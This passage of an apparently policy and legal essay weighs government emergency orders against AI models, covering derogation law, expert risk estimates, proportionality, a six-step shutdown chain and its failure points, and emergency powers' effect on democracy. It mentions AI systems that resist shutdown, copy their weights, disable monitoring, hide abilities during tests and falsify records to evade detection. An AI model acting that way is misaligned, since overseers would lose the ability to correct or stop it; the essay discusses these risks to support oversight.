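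An American judge reached a similar result that year in a suit by a retired nuclear safety officer and a Spanish journalist. The judge found no "credible threat of harm" and also noted that the US government did not control the collider (Zyga 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). CERN has since run the collider at about six times the highest collision energy it reached in 2009. Physicists have not detected a black hole, and they have used the collider to discover the Higgs boson.

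Fears about AI pass the German test much more easily. Leading researchers describe step by step how a model could help someone make a pathogen or could resist shutdown, and the companies that build the models test for both. There is also no long natural record to suggest that frontier models are safe, as there is for high-energy particle collisions, which cosmic rays have caused in the upper atmosphere for billions of years.

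However, the test does not determine which precautions a government should take. The woman was trying to force a government to act, and the court largely left it to the executive to assess scientific disputes, provided that it had consulted the available expertise. German judges would probably show similar deference to a government that consulted experts on AI, whether it then imposed restrictions or did nothing.

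### What "imminent" means in human-rights law

Human-rights treaties set a higher threshold for derogation, a state's formal, temporary suspension of some of its human-rights obligations during a public emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows derogation if the emergency "threatens the life of the nation" and the state has officially proclaimed it. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule, which also covers war. Both treaties allow only the measures that the situation strictly requires, and neither ever permits torture.

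Most orders against AI companies would not need a derogation. The rights to property and free expression already allow proportionate restrictions, so Britain could close a data centre for a week without suspending either right. It would need a derogation to detain people without trial because they might misuse AI, much as the frightened governments in Bostrom's scenario jail possible attackers.

The usual test comes from the Greek case. Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967 and suspended many rights, saying that they were preventing a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a complaint. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined such complaints, set out four conditions for a public emergency:

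- The danger is actual or imminent.
- Its effects involve the whole nation.
- It threatens the continuance of the organised life of the community.
- It is exceptional, in that the restrictions the convention normally permits are plainly inadequate.

The European Commission of Human Rights found that the officers who seized power in Greece in 1967 had not shown an actual or imminent danger. Greece left the Council of Europe before the other members could suspend it. The case shows why the Commission asked for evidence that the danger was near, because a government that wants more power can always say that it is preventing some harm.

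The European Court of Human Rights later relaxed the condition in *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009). After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Britain derogated so that it could indefinitely detain foreigners it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. Al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain, and no other European state had derogated. Eight of the nine British judges who heard the case in 2004 accepted that there was an emergency. The ninth, Lord Hoffmann, thought that terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation, and that laws like this one were the greater threat.

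The European court agreed with the majority. It said that states do not have to wait for a disaster before acting, and noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had since shown the danger to be real. It also said that an emergency does not have to be brief. Britain still lost, because the law let officials detain only foreigners although British citizens posed a similar threat. The June 2026 order against Anthropic raises a similar question, since Americans can also misuse a model.

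Some AI catastrophes could meet the "actual or imminent" condition. If AI agents were spreading through hospital networks across the country, the danger would be actual. A harder case is a developer that plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, when tests show that the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A government could argue that this danger was imminent even though an attack might be months away, because no order can recall published weights. *A and Others* supports this argument to some extent, because Britain did not know when an attack would come either.

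A general fear that AI will escape human control within ten years would probably not justify emergency powers. Britain had intelligence about an organisation that had recently killed almost 3,000 people and was still trying to kill more. The court was flexible about how soon the attack had to come, but it relied on evidence about a known attacker. The Siracusa Principles, which a group of legal experts drafted in 1984 as a guide to the covenant, also reject emergency measures based merely on "an apprehension of potential danger". They do not bind courts, but most long-range warnings about AI fit that description fairly well.

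### What the experts estimate

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there is no frequency to calculate, and estimates of its probability come from asking people. Some are personal judgements, like the one Hubinger gave in September 2026. A year earlier, Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Neither published a calculation for his figure.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Most of the researchers they invited did not reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond.

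In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, had specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) spend months debating their estimates of the risk of human extinction. The institute paid for accuracy where it could check the answers and rewarded good explanations. The two groups' estimates ended almost as far apart as they had started.

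The institute asked a more practical question in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology to estimate the annual chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that chance would change if AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems.

| Who gave the estimate | Harm and period | Estimate |
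|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power | 5% or 10% (median) |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
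| Biosecurity and biology experts, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, per year | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with models as good as top virologists (medians) |

The figures cover different harms and periods, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the extinction estimates alone range from 0.38% by 2100 to above 10% within ten years. The older figures also predate several years of rapid progress.

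### Whether the estimates can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not use probability estimates of human extinction from AI at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters can rely only on their judgement. They think expressing that judgement as a percentage makes it look more precise than it is.

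A good record on other questions does little to show that a forecaster's estimates for very unlikely disasters are accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of a hundred disasters whose true probability is one in 10,000. Most likely none of them happens. But if the true probability of each were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance that none happened. The record would therefore barely distinguish a good forecaster from one whose estimates were a hundred times too high. It would be similarly hard to identify forecasters who put the risk far too low.

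In 2025, the institute checked the short-term predictions from its tournament and found that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two systems did. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low long-term estimates somewhat. But the best short-term forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others, so the check did not show whose long-term estimate to believe.

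Defenders of the estimates reply that a government can't avoid assuming some probability, because spending nothing on a risk means acting as though it were tiny. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats "we don't know" as a reason to do nothing, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate enough for every decision. Almost any estimate in the table is high enough to justify a cheap measure, such as testing models or keeping a register of chips. Whether a more expensive order is justified depends on whose estimate the official uses.

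Most orders also require a narrower estimate than the headline ones. An official who is thinking of suspending one model for a month needs to know the risk from that model in that month. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years and ten leading models, each model would carry a risk of about one in 11,000 each month. That is slightly below the threshold of one in 10,000 for the earlier $12 billion order, using Posner's value for extinction. But Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so the risk would not be spread evenly, and nearly all of his 10% belongs to models that do not exist yet. His estimate is a reason to prepare for those models, but it is very little help in deciding whether to suspend one that is on sale today.

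### What would narrow the dispute

Evidence about particular models should reduce disagreement more than arguments about the whole century have. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best events they found was an independent evaluator concluding that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The two groups agreed far more about the next few years than about the long run.

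This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that testing models will settle how likely extinction is. But an official can decide whether to issue an emergency order without settling that question, because people who disagree about the risk of extinction by 2100 can still agree on what a model would have to do next month to justify an order.

A useful threshold would specify the test, who runs it, the result that would trigger government action, and what that action would be. For biology, evaluators could ask novices to carry out a harmless version of dangerous laboratory work, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Legislators could decide in advance that if the group with the model succeeds twice as often, the government may suspend the model's help with such work for thirty days. For loss of control, outside testers could count how often a model tries to copy its weights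 or disable its monitoring when it has the chance. Worried people and sceptics would both have to agree beforehand that a bad result counts in favour of an emergency order and a clean one counts against it.

The biology study illustrates the problem with defining a threshold without agreeing on a response. Most of the experts expected models to match the top virologists only after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 model already had. By the experts' estimates, the annual risk of a major epidemic had just risen fivefold, yet nobody had agreed what a government should do about it. The experts also estimated that safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%, so the obvious response was milder than a shutdown.

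Thresholds can also fail because the tests are unreliable. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Testers may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find, and a test designed for one generation of models may be too easy for the next. The rules therefore have to specify what happens when a result is unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards. That approach is sensible when the precaution is a filter that blocks some questions about viruses, but officials should have to get a clearer result before taking a model away from everyone who uses it.

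## Whether an order would be effective and proportionate

An order against a dangerous model can still be a mistake if it would barely reduce the danger or would do more harm than it prevents. The last three steps of the proportionality test are to check whether the order would help, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the benefit is worth the harm.

Two orders that officials might consider would differ in effectiveness and proportionality. The first is a thirty-day suspension of a single hosted model, meaning one that runs only on computers its developer owns or rents and that customers reach over the internet. The second is a six-month halt to all large training runs in the United States.

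Both orders would probably count as helping, because a measure only has to contribute something towards its aim. But how much an order helps affects the final weighing.

### Switching off a running model

A developer that cooperates can suspend a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Stopping a model is much harder when the developer refuses or has lost control of it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one computer will not stop them.

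In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could both quickly and legally stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They treat a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the most expensive and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
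| 1. Notice the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Cut network access and cancel credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
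| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The white paper's main example is a moderately dangerous agent that a mid-sized company has adapted from a licensed model and runs on rented machines. The agent has broken into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals. The original developer cannot control the adapted version, and the company sees nothing wrong because the agent gives it false records. The paper is not about a civilisation-threatening emergency, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles.

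If each of the first five steps had a one-in-five chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, all five would fail only about once in 3,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause several failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise act. The chance of reaching the last step could then be far higher.

The last step is also weak, because data centres can run without the grid. In two recent events, they lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July the government asked East Coast data centres to leave the grid so that residents could run their air conditioning. Data centres are also becoming less dependent on the grid. According to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, Anthropic is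 investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its own sites.

According to the white paper, a court order is the realistic way to shut a system down if the companies involved will not act voluntarily, though getting one takes time. An order to the building's operator would be more useful than one to the electricity company, because the operator can also turn off the generators. The white paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

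Its analysis leaves out agents that can move to new computers faster than officials can find them. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down a system that remains inside data centres is fairly straightforward, but that tracking down one that has spread could be effectively impossible. A suspension order is therefore most reliable while the developer still has the only copies.

### How often people have stopped harmful AI

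In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez studied how people have stopped harmful AI systems in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses since 2003. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

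In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a California shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop.

Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 incidents that ended in a stop. Government agencies ordered 58 of the stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. Technical cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, accounted for only 32.

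Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems, and found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340, somebody had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, either legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) or technology (126) was missing.

This suggests that governments mainly lack legal powers, but for the systems that emergency powers are meant for, the main gap is technical. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases involving AI agents and in 51 of the 64 cases involving physical harm. A law that gives officials authority over these systems but doesn't require companies to build a way to stop them would often achieve little.

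The evidence on agents is thin, however. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another kind of system. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators had tried to correct it.

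Perez acknowledges other limits. The database contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a harm that somebody quietly prevented, so the 80% figure does not describe AI harms in general. In about 80% of incidents, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. When Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, five needed correcting. The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

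Perez's survey of 40 laws, standards and company policies found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Three of these apply to a system while it is running:

- The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, but gives no public authority the power to use it.
- An older South Korean law than the AI Basic Act lets the head of any central agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.
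- A Vietnamese law that took effect in March 2026 lets agencies require a suspension after a serious incident.

None of the 40 covers the servers a system runs on, their chips or the power supply, so none would help much with the last three steps in the white paper's table. None fully explains how to coordinate a shutdown, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart.

### Open weights and foreign rivals

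A suspension achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another model, an issue in the dispute over Fable. It also comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to restricting the release of weights. But they say there are not even working prototypes of models that run only on approved hardware or that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes.

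When only one developer has a dangerous ability, an order remains useful until rivals catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while. The strongest models with open weights are Chinese, so an ability that only one American model has today may be freely available in well under a year. A month's suspension could still give defenders time to repair software.

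### What a national training halt would delay

The United States could enforce a crude halt with existing technology. Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of measures that governments might need, and find no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, setting a limit on computing power or restricting what a whole data centre does. Controls built into the chips or their software would let inspectors intervene more selectively, but these have the lowest readiness rating, so a halt imposed soon would probably interrupt a lot of harmless work.

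It is less clear how much time a halt would gain. In November, Anthropic postponed its next round of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, by at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

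A six-week postponement gains so little because the company's other research continues. Staff can still run smaller experiments and use existing models to help with the work. The same would be true under a national order that stopped only the largest training runs. Such an order would delay progress more than one company's decision did, because it would cover every American developer, but a six-month halt would probably delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six months.

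Companies could also keep building data centres during the halt. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the computing power available for AI would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, companies would have almost 1.8 times as much computing power after six months, which they could use to make up some of the lost time. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan to avoid this by pausing the production of new AI chips worldwide. They think this plan could delay dangerous AI by decades.

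A halt may also give developers time to fix security problems, a benefit that a forecast of capabilities does not measure. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 such problems in its internal systems. Such fixes reduce the chance of someone stealing a dangerous model, even if the halt delays the model by only three days.

Critics also object that China would overtake the United States during a halt. ChinaTalk argues that this fear is exaggerated, because Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. They train on the answers of American models, copy published methods and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. It concludes that limiting computing power would use up part of the American lead, while delaying releases might even preserve it.

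A complete halt would be riskier than either, since Chinese developers could keep catching up while the leader stood still. Six months is shorter than most estimates of the American lead. But Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead. A national halt short enough to preserve the lead would therefore leave most of the safety work unfinished, unless the government used the time to negotiate an agreement with China. Lifland supports a pause partly because it could allow time for that negotiation.

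### Whether something milder would do

Whether a milder measure would protect people as well as an order depends largely on how officials describe their aim. If the aim is to stop a model from helping people design viruses, a filter on biology questions may work as well as suspending the model. If officials say their aim is to reduce AI risk as much as possible, almost nothing milder than a complete ban will do as well. A judge should therefore insist that officials name a particular danger.

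To prevent people from misusing a hosted model, officials could first ask the developer to block the dangerous function. This fails if users keep finding ways around the block, or if dangerous requests look the same as harmless ones. The developer could then restrict the function to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, so that hospitals and software companies keep access. That fails if criminals take over customers' accounts faster than the developer can close them. A thirty-day suspension becomes necessary when neither measure works and serious harm could happen before the developer finds a better one.

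If the model itself is misbehaving, checking customers will not help. The developer may be able to remove the model's internet access or require a person to approve each action, and either would leave it available for ordinary questions. If the model can get around those limits, the developer should take it offline, and the order would have to cover the developer's own use as well.

Milder alternatives to a national training halt include testing before each training run, placing evaluators inside companies, and ordering a single developer to stop. Stopping one developer works if only that developer is close to a dangerous ability or has unusually poor security. It works poorly if the danger comes from the general direction of research, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

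Another alternative is Amodei's waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same AI Futures model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimate similar delays to superintelligence.

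These are medians from wide ranges, and the two sets of figures are not independent, but they suggest that some milder measures achieve more than harsher ones. A 14-day wait keeps existing products available to customers and lets the company continue training, yet in this model it delays dangerous capabilities far more than postponing one training run by six weeks. This is because the wait slows the use of AI to improve AI, which the postponement hardly affects.

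A national halt would be necessary only if the milder measures had failed for several developers at once. For example, outside testers might find that models from three companies hide their abilities during tests. Officials could then no longer use tests to tell a safe training run from a dangerous one, and waiting periods would not help if nobody could learn anything reliable during them.

### Alexy's Weight Formula

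Officials still have to decide whether the harm an order prevents is worth the harm it does. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy expressed this last step as a formula:

W = (Ii × Wi × Ri) / (Ij × Wj × Rj)

For an AI order, the top line is for protecting people from the danger and the bottom line is for the freedoms the order restricts. I is how seriously each interest would be harmed if the other prevailed. On the top line, that means how much worse off people would be without the order, so an ineffective order scores low. W with a single subscript letter is the general importance of the interest, apart from the case at hand, and R is the reliability of the evidence. Protection outweighs the freedoms if the result is above 1, and the order fails if it is below 1.

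Alexy scores seriousness as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). In his tobacco example, compulsory health warnings interfere lightly with a company's freedom to trade, a ban on cigarette machines moderately, and a ban on all tobacco products seriously. He scores the reliability of the evidence for a claim as 1 if the claim is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible, and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

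These examples give both interests equal general importance. A national training halt would certainly and seriously interfere with the freedom of developers and their customers. If the feared harm is grave but the evidence for it is weak, the calculation is (4 × 1 × 1/4) / (4 × 1 × 1) = 0.25, and the order fails. With the same harm and evidence, a duty to report test results would interfere only lightly, so the calculation is (4 × 1 × 1/4) / (1 × 1 × 1) = 1, a tie. The table gives the results for every combination when the feared harm is grave.

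| Evidence for a grave harm | Light interference | Moderate interference | Serious interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Plausible | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Certain | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A thirty-day suspension of one model is probably a moderate interference. The government would need at least plausible evidence of the danger to balance that interference, and better evidence to clearly outweigh it. When the two sides balance, Alexy leaves the decision to the legislature. That favours measures a legislature has approved in advance over an official's new use of an old statute.

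The scale's highest score is 4, which applies both to an accident that kills 50 people and to the extinction of humanity, so nobody can justify a harsh order on weak evidence by describing a larger disaster. In the expected-loss calculation, by contrast, the probability needed to justify an order keeps falling as the harm grows.

Defenders of the magnitude argument object that this ceiling discards the most important fact about the risk, because a judge would give the same score to 50 deaths as to eight billion, a number 160 million times larger. Alexy also describes a finer scale, with nine grades from 1 to 256, which would separate the two disasters. But the outcome then depends on how the judge grades the evidence. Suppose extinction scores 256 and a national halt scores 64. If weak evidence still counts as 1/4, the two sides tie. If the scale for evidence is equally fine and the weakest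 evidence counts as 1/256, the ratio is 1/64 and the halt fails badly.

The coarse scale can also give alarming claims too much weight. It assigns a one-in-a-million danger the same 1/4 as a much more likely one, as long as neither claim is evidently false. A judge would first have to require a coherent account of how the harm could happen, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in the collider case.

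The formula treats well-measured risks differently because the reliability of the evidence is separate from the probability of the harm. Suppose repeated tests had established that continuing a certain kind of training carried a 1% chance of killing millions of people. Exposing the public to that chance is itself a grave harm, and the evidence for it would be certain, so the cases for and against even a national halt would tie. Under this approach, supporters of a halt would gain more from better measurements of the risk than from arguments about how terrible extinction would be.

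### Germany's reactors after Fukushima

Germany issued a pre-emptive order of this kind in 2011. On 11 March a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Four days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all the country's plants. An eighth reactor was already out of service and stayed off.

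State governments supervise reactors in Germany, so the federal environment ministry asked them to issue the orders. It relied on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that allows a temporary shutdown if a plant breaches its licence or the law, or if its condition could endanger people. On 18 March the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop operating its two reactors at Biblis.

RWE obeyed the order and sued. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the order was unlawful because the state had not given RWE a hearing beforehand, the conditions in the Atomic Energy Act had not been met, and officials had not properly exercised their discretion. The Federal Administrative Court refused to let Hesse appeal.

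Fukushima gave the government a reasonable argument for a review, because it showed that engineers in a wealthy country could badly underestimate a rare danger, and German engineers might have made similar mistakes. But the accident revealed no fault at Biblis, which no tsunami could reach. Experts could have inspected the reactors while they ran and shut down any with a serious weakness. The order responded to a general loss of confidence, but the Act required a danger at the plant itself.

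A national training halt after an AI disaster abroad would raise the same problem. The disaster would be good evidence that developers can misjudge their models, but officials would still have to show why it meant that a particular American training run was dangerous. A law written for the purpose could set a different condition for a halt, such as a serious accident anywhere involving a similar model.

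RWE then claimed €235 million in compensation for the three months. Two other companies, E.ON and EnBW, claimed about €380 million and €260 million. German courts rejected both claims in 2016 because the two companies had not challenged their own shutdown orders in 2011, and a prompt lawsuit could have prevented the losses. RWE later dropped its claim.

By then the temporary shutdown had become permanent, because in the summer of 2011 parliament had withdrawn the right to operate all eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest. The Constitutional Court upheld most of that law in 2016 but required compensation for some wasted investments and lost production rights. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for the permanent closures, not for the three-month shutdown.

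If American law followed the rule under which E.ON and EnBW lost their claims, an AI developer would have to challenge a suspension almost at once to keep its right to compensation, while asking the same officials to let its model back online.

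## Whether emergency powers stay limited and accepted

In 2011 Germany ordered its oldest reactors shut down for three months, and none of them restarted. People who distrust emergency powers expect most such powers to outlast the emergency in the same way. No government has held emergency powers over AI long enough to test this, so the evidence comes from wars, coups, floods and a pandemic.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

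A state of emergency is a formal declaration that gives the executive extra powers and usually lets it suspend some rights. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for one, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier account of their research, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), gave a figure of 59% after adjusting for economic development and inequality. That analysis drew on 54 cases of serious decline, identified from country ratings by more than 3,000 experts for the V-Dem Institute. Both percentages are relative increases, so if a democracy normally has a 2% chance of starting to decline in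 a given year, a 75% increase raises it to 3.5%.

Neither figure shows that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who is already dismantling a democracy has an obvious reason to declare an emergency, and a war or a coup attempt can both prompt a declaration and damage democracy directly. An economic crisis can also weaken a democracy without any declaration, and Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during such a crisis.

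These explanations are hard to separate in Turkey's case. President Erdoğan's party had been tightening its control of the courts and the media for years before the failed coup of 2016. Under the state of emergency that followed, the government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil society groups. It also pushed through a new constitution while its opponents could barely campaign. Turkey's decline had already begun, but the government could hardly have done so much so quickly without the emergency.

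The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* finds that emergencies similarly accelerated democratic decline in Hungary and Venezuela, and did so to a lesser extent in India and South Korea. Because the researchers chose five countries where democracy had already declined, the comparison is good evidence of how leaders exploit emergencies but doesn't show how often they do.

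What happens to democracy after a government declares an emergency seems to depend heavily on the reason for declaring it. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, followed 170 countries from 1960 to 2019, comparing each country with its own past and with worldwide trends. Democracy scores fell when governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, and did not change when the reason was terrorism. When the reason was a natural disaster, scores rose by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about seventeen times the change in disaster years generally, so the rise probably reflects something else about those countries.

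Even the direction of that result is disputed. IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, which covers nearly 100 democracies from the 1970s to 2021, reports that repeated disasters can cause democratic decline, mainly through emergency measures that are hard to reverse. The samples may explain part of the difference. Rydén and colleagues included dictatorships, which have more room to improve than democracies do. An earthquake can embarrass a dictatorship into tolerating critics, as one did in Mexico in 1985.

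An AI emergency could resemble a natural disaster or a political conflict. Officials who stop a swarm of AI agents from attacking hospitals have no obvious opponent to weaken, much like officials responding to a flood. An order against a company that is suing the government is more like an emergency declared over a protest, because officials could use it to weaken an opponent.

Another test of emergency powers is whether they save lives. In natural disasters between 1990 and 2011 in up to 122 countries, more people died, for a given number of people affected, where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. However, the pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so it is doubtful that using the powers caused the additional deaths. Countries that write such constitutions may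 instead be worse governed.

All this evidence concerns powers far broader than a shutdown order. A president who can suspend an AI model for thirty days cannot use that power to arrest judges or close newspapers. The findings apply better to permanent compute controls.

### What governments did during Covid-19

Nearly every government faced the pandemic at about the same time, so researchers could compare how governments responded to the same emergency. This partly solves the problem of separating cause from effect.

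*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) scored the conduct of 144 countries from March to December 2020 on seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, police brutality, official disinformation and restrictions on the media. It counted lockdowns and school closures as violations only if they were indefinite, discriminatory, disproportionate or brutally enforced. Even by this lenient standard, only 14 countries had no violations. Ninety seriously restricted the media, 51 imposed measures with no time limit, and 29 severely weakened the legislature's ability to hold the executive to account.

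Governments often defended such violations as necessary to save lives. Edgell and colleagues found no overall relationship between violations and reported deaths, after allowing for health spending, the age of the population and other differences. Official death counts are unreliable, particularly where the government controls the press, but the result was much the same for the 63 countries with figures on excess deaths. The study cannot rule out that violations helped in some cases, but it shifts the burden of proof to officials who say that a dangerous AI model leaves no time for a hearing, or that journalists must not report on it.

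Governments also committed fewer violations as the pandemic went on. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) extended the same data to June 2021. The number of countries with major violations had fallen from 37 to 19, and the number with none had doubled from 17 to 34. The paper concluded that the worst fears for democracy had not come true, though many countries still had measures with no end date.

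A government's record before the pandemic was a fairly good guide to its behavior during it. Countries with higher democracy scores in 2019 committed fewer violations, although some democracies did badly. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites work showing that the risk of democratic decline was lower where the rule of law was stronger. It also cites several studies in which the pandemic worsened a decline already under way, in countries such as Hungary, India and El Salvador.

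Emergency powers probably speed up a decline more often than they start one. This should worry Americans more than the general averages do, given Judge Lin's findings about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

### Expiry dates

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States was still under four states of emergency, including one from the banking crisis of 1933, as the journalist Becky Little recounts. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under that act, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

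Presidents renew most national emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48. The oldest on the Brennan Center's list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026, began in November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Six of those still in force date from before 2000. Another Iran emergency technically lapsed in 2018 because the White House renewed it two months late, but presidents have kept renewing it since.

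Most of these emergencies, though, support sanctions on foreign governments, criminals and terrorists, and few Americans notice them. Expiry dates can also end emergencies when officials lose interest. The emergencies over swine flu in 2009 and power grid security in 2020 appear to have ended because nobody renewed them. But an expiry date does little to restrain an official who wants to keep the power and can extend it alone.

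Requiring a legislative vote to renew powers is better, though legislators also renew them freely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions.

A government can also get around a time limit on emergency powers by declaring a new emergency or issuing a new order. Hungary has been under at least one state of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine, and some of these have overlapped. Officials could similarly suspend an AI developer's model for thirty days, then issue a new order against an updated version. To prevent this, an AI law would need to treat consecutive orders against the same developer as one order unless officials could cite new evidence.

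### Votes to end an emergency

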